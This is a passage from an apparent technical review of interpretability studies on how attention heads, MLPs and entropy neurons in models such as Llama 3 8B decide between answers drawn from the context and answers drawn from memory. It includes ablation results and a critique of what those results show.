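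They then patched each component's direct effect on the answer. About ten heads were enough to make an answer from the text very unlikely, while answers from memory required more than 30. The paper lists 14 context heads for each model, but 30 memory heads for Vicuna, 55 for Phi-3 and 83 for Llama 3 8B. This fits Yu and colleagues' difficulty in promoting memory with one head.

Six of Llama 3 8B's 14 context heads are also among its 83 memory heads, though only about one would be expected by chance. Basu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two groups overlap little. Removing all 83 memory heads would also remove those six, which help the model read the text.

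### What a larger set costs

If the effect is spread across many heads, one option is to change more of them, as Jin and colleagues did when they removed 5% of heads. Pham and colleagues' curves suggest that there is little to gain from going far beyond the point where the curves flatten, and each added head may have other functions.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads took away only 4.7% of the benefit that GPT-2 medium gets from seeing random text repeated, and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. Removing a group of 184 of GPT-2 large's 720 heads took away 108.5%, so repetition made its predictions slightly worse. But this also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, so the probability of the right next token fell by a factor of about 120 on average. That is far too much damage for a repair, although repairs of knowledge conflicts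 usually change far fewer than 184 heads.

A smaller, better-chosen set of heads can sometimes do more than a larger one. In OPT-2.7B, Pham and colleagues switched 47.6% of answers by setting 30 heads to zero. When they narrowed the set to heads that strongly supported one of the two answers, an average of 14 per question, they switched 99.4%. But on facts about real people and events, narrowing the set this way made almost no difference, probably because fewer heads support just one answer for those facts.

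### The part played by MLPs

Changing attention heads also leaves in place whatever the MLPs add to the memorised answer. Basu and colleagues tested this with two separate changes, both meant to make the models use the text in prompts they had answered from memory.

The first change multiplied the largest attention score on the text by 10 before the softmax, in every head of the three most important context layers. In Llama 3 8B, that is 96 heads. If one token has a score of 1 and twenty others have scores of 0, this raises the first token's share of the attention from 12% to 99.9%. The change made the models answer from the text on 92% of the questions.

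The second change blocked the direct contribution of the most important memory MLPs to the logits, without altering any head. It made the models answer from the context on 68% of the questions. The paper's main text describes replacing the MLPs' outputs with averages, but its appendix describes setting them to zero, so it is unclear which method produced this figure.

The 68% is good evidence that these MLPs helped keep the memorised answer ahead. But the attention change had a larger effect, which shows that a strong enough change to heads can overcome the MLPs' contribution. Both results come from prompts with a dash in place of the answer, so they show that the models can be made to use whatever is there. Making them prefer a believable false answer would be a harder test.

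Even when the models answered from memory, one of the context heads usually still attended to the right place in the text. Basu and colleagues used this head to find the relevant passage and pointed to that passage in the prompt. This improved accuracy on ordinary questions by up to 9% without changing any head or MLP, but it requires running the model again with the new prompt.

### Entropy neurons

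Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied a much smaller part of the MLPs, called entropy neurons. These neurons change how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible words, but hardly change the words' ranking. Their output points mostly in directions that have little effect on any logit. It can still make the residual stream larger, which increases the final normalisation's divisor and shrinks all the logits together. If "London" leads "Warsaw" by 4 logits and the divisor grows by a third, the lead falls to 3. If these were the only two possible words, the probability of "London" would fall from 98% to 95%, and it would still rank first.

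Earlier work had suggested that these neurons limit copying from the context. Tighidet and colleagues tested this in five models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, with prompts that state something false and then repeat the sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They selected at most 0.2% of the neurons in the last MLP and replaced their activations with averages. They then sorted the answers into context, memory and neither:

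| Model | Prompts on which the kind of answer changed | Neither → context | Memory → context | Memory → context, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The last three columns give shares of the answers that were originally of the first kind. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in choosing between memory and context. In every model, the total effect was larger than for at least 91% of random sets of neurons, but it was tiny, as expected from neurons that barely affect the ranking of words.

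Most of the answers that switched to match the context had previously matched neither the context nor the model's memory. In three of the five models, changing random neurons moved more answers from memory to context than changing the entropy neurons did. The experiment therefore supports a small role for entropy neurons in limiting copying, but it does not explain why models prefer memorised answers.

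Other replacement values had much larger effects. Raising the neurons' activations far above their averages changed the kind of answer on 99.5% of prompts in Llama 3 8B. A change that large may simply mean the model no longer works normally.

### Changing heads and MLPs together

If both heads and MLPs support the memorised answer, it is natural to change both, as ReDeEP's repair does by strengthening copying heads and weakening selected MLPs. This could also reduce compensation, since late MLPs cause part of it. Basu and colleagues did not report combining their two changes, so it's unclear from their results how much changing both would add to the 92% from attention alone.

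Changing MLPs is also less precise than changing heads. The seven memory MLPs listed for Llama 3 8B, out of 32 MLPs in total, hold about 1.2 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. Basu and colleagues blocked only their direct contribution to the logits, which limits the damage because later layers still receive the MLPs' normal output. But the same MLPs contribute to other facts and to ordinary text, and the 68% measures only how often the model answered from the text, not any damage to those other functions.
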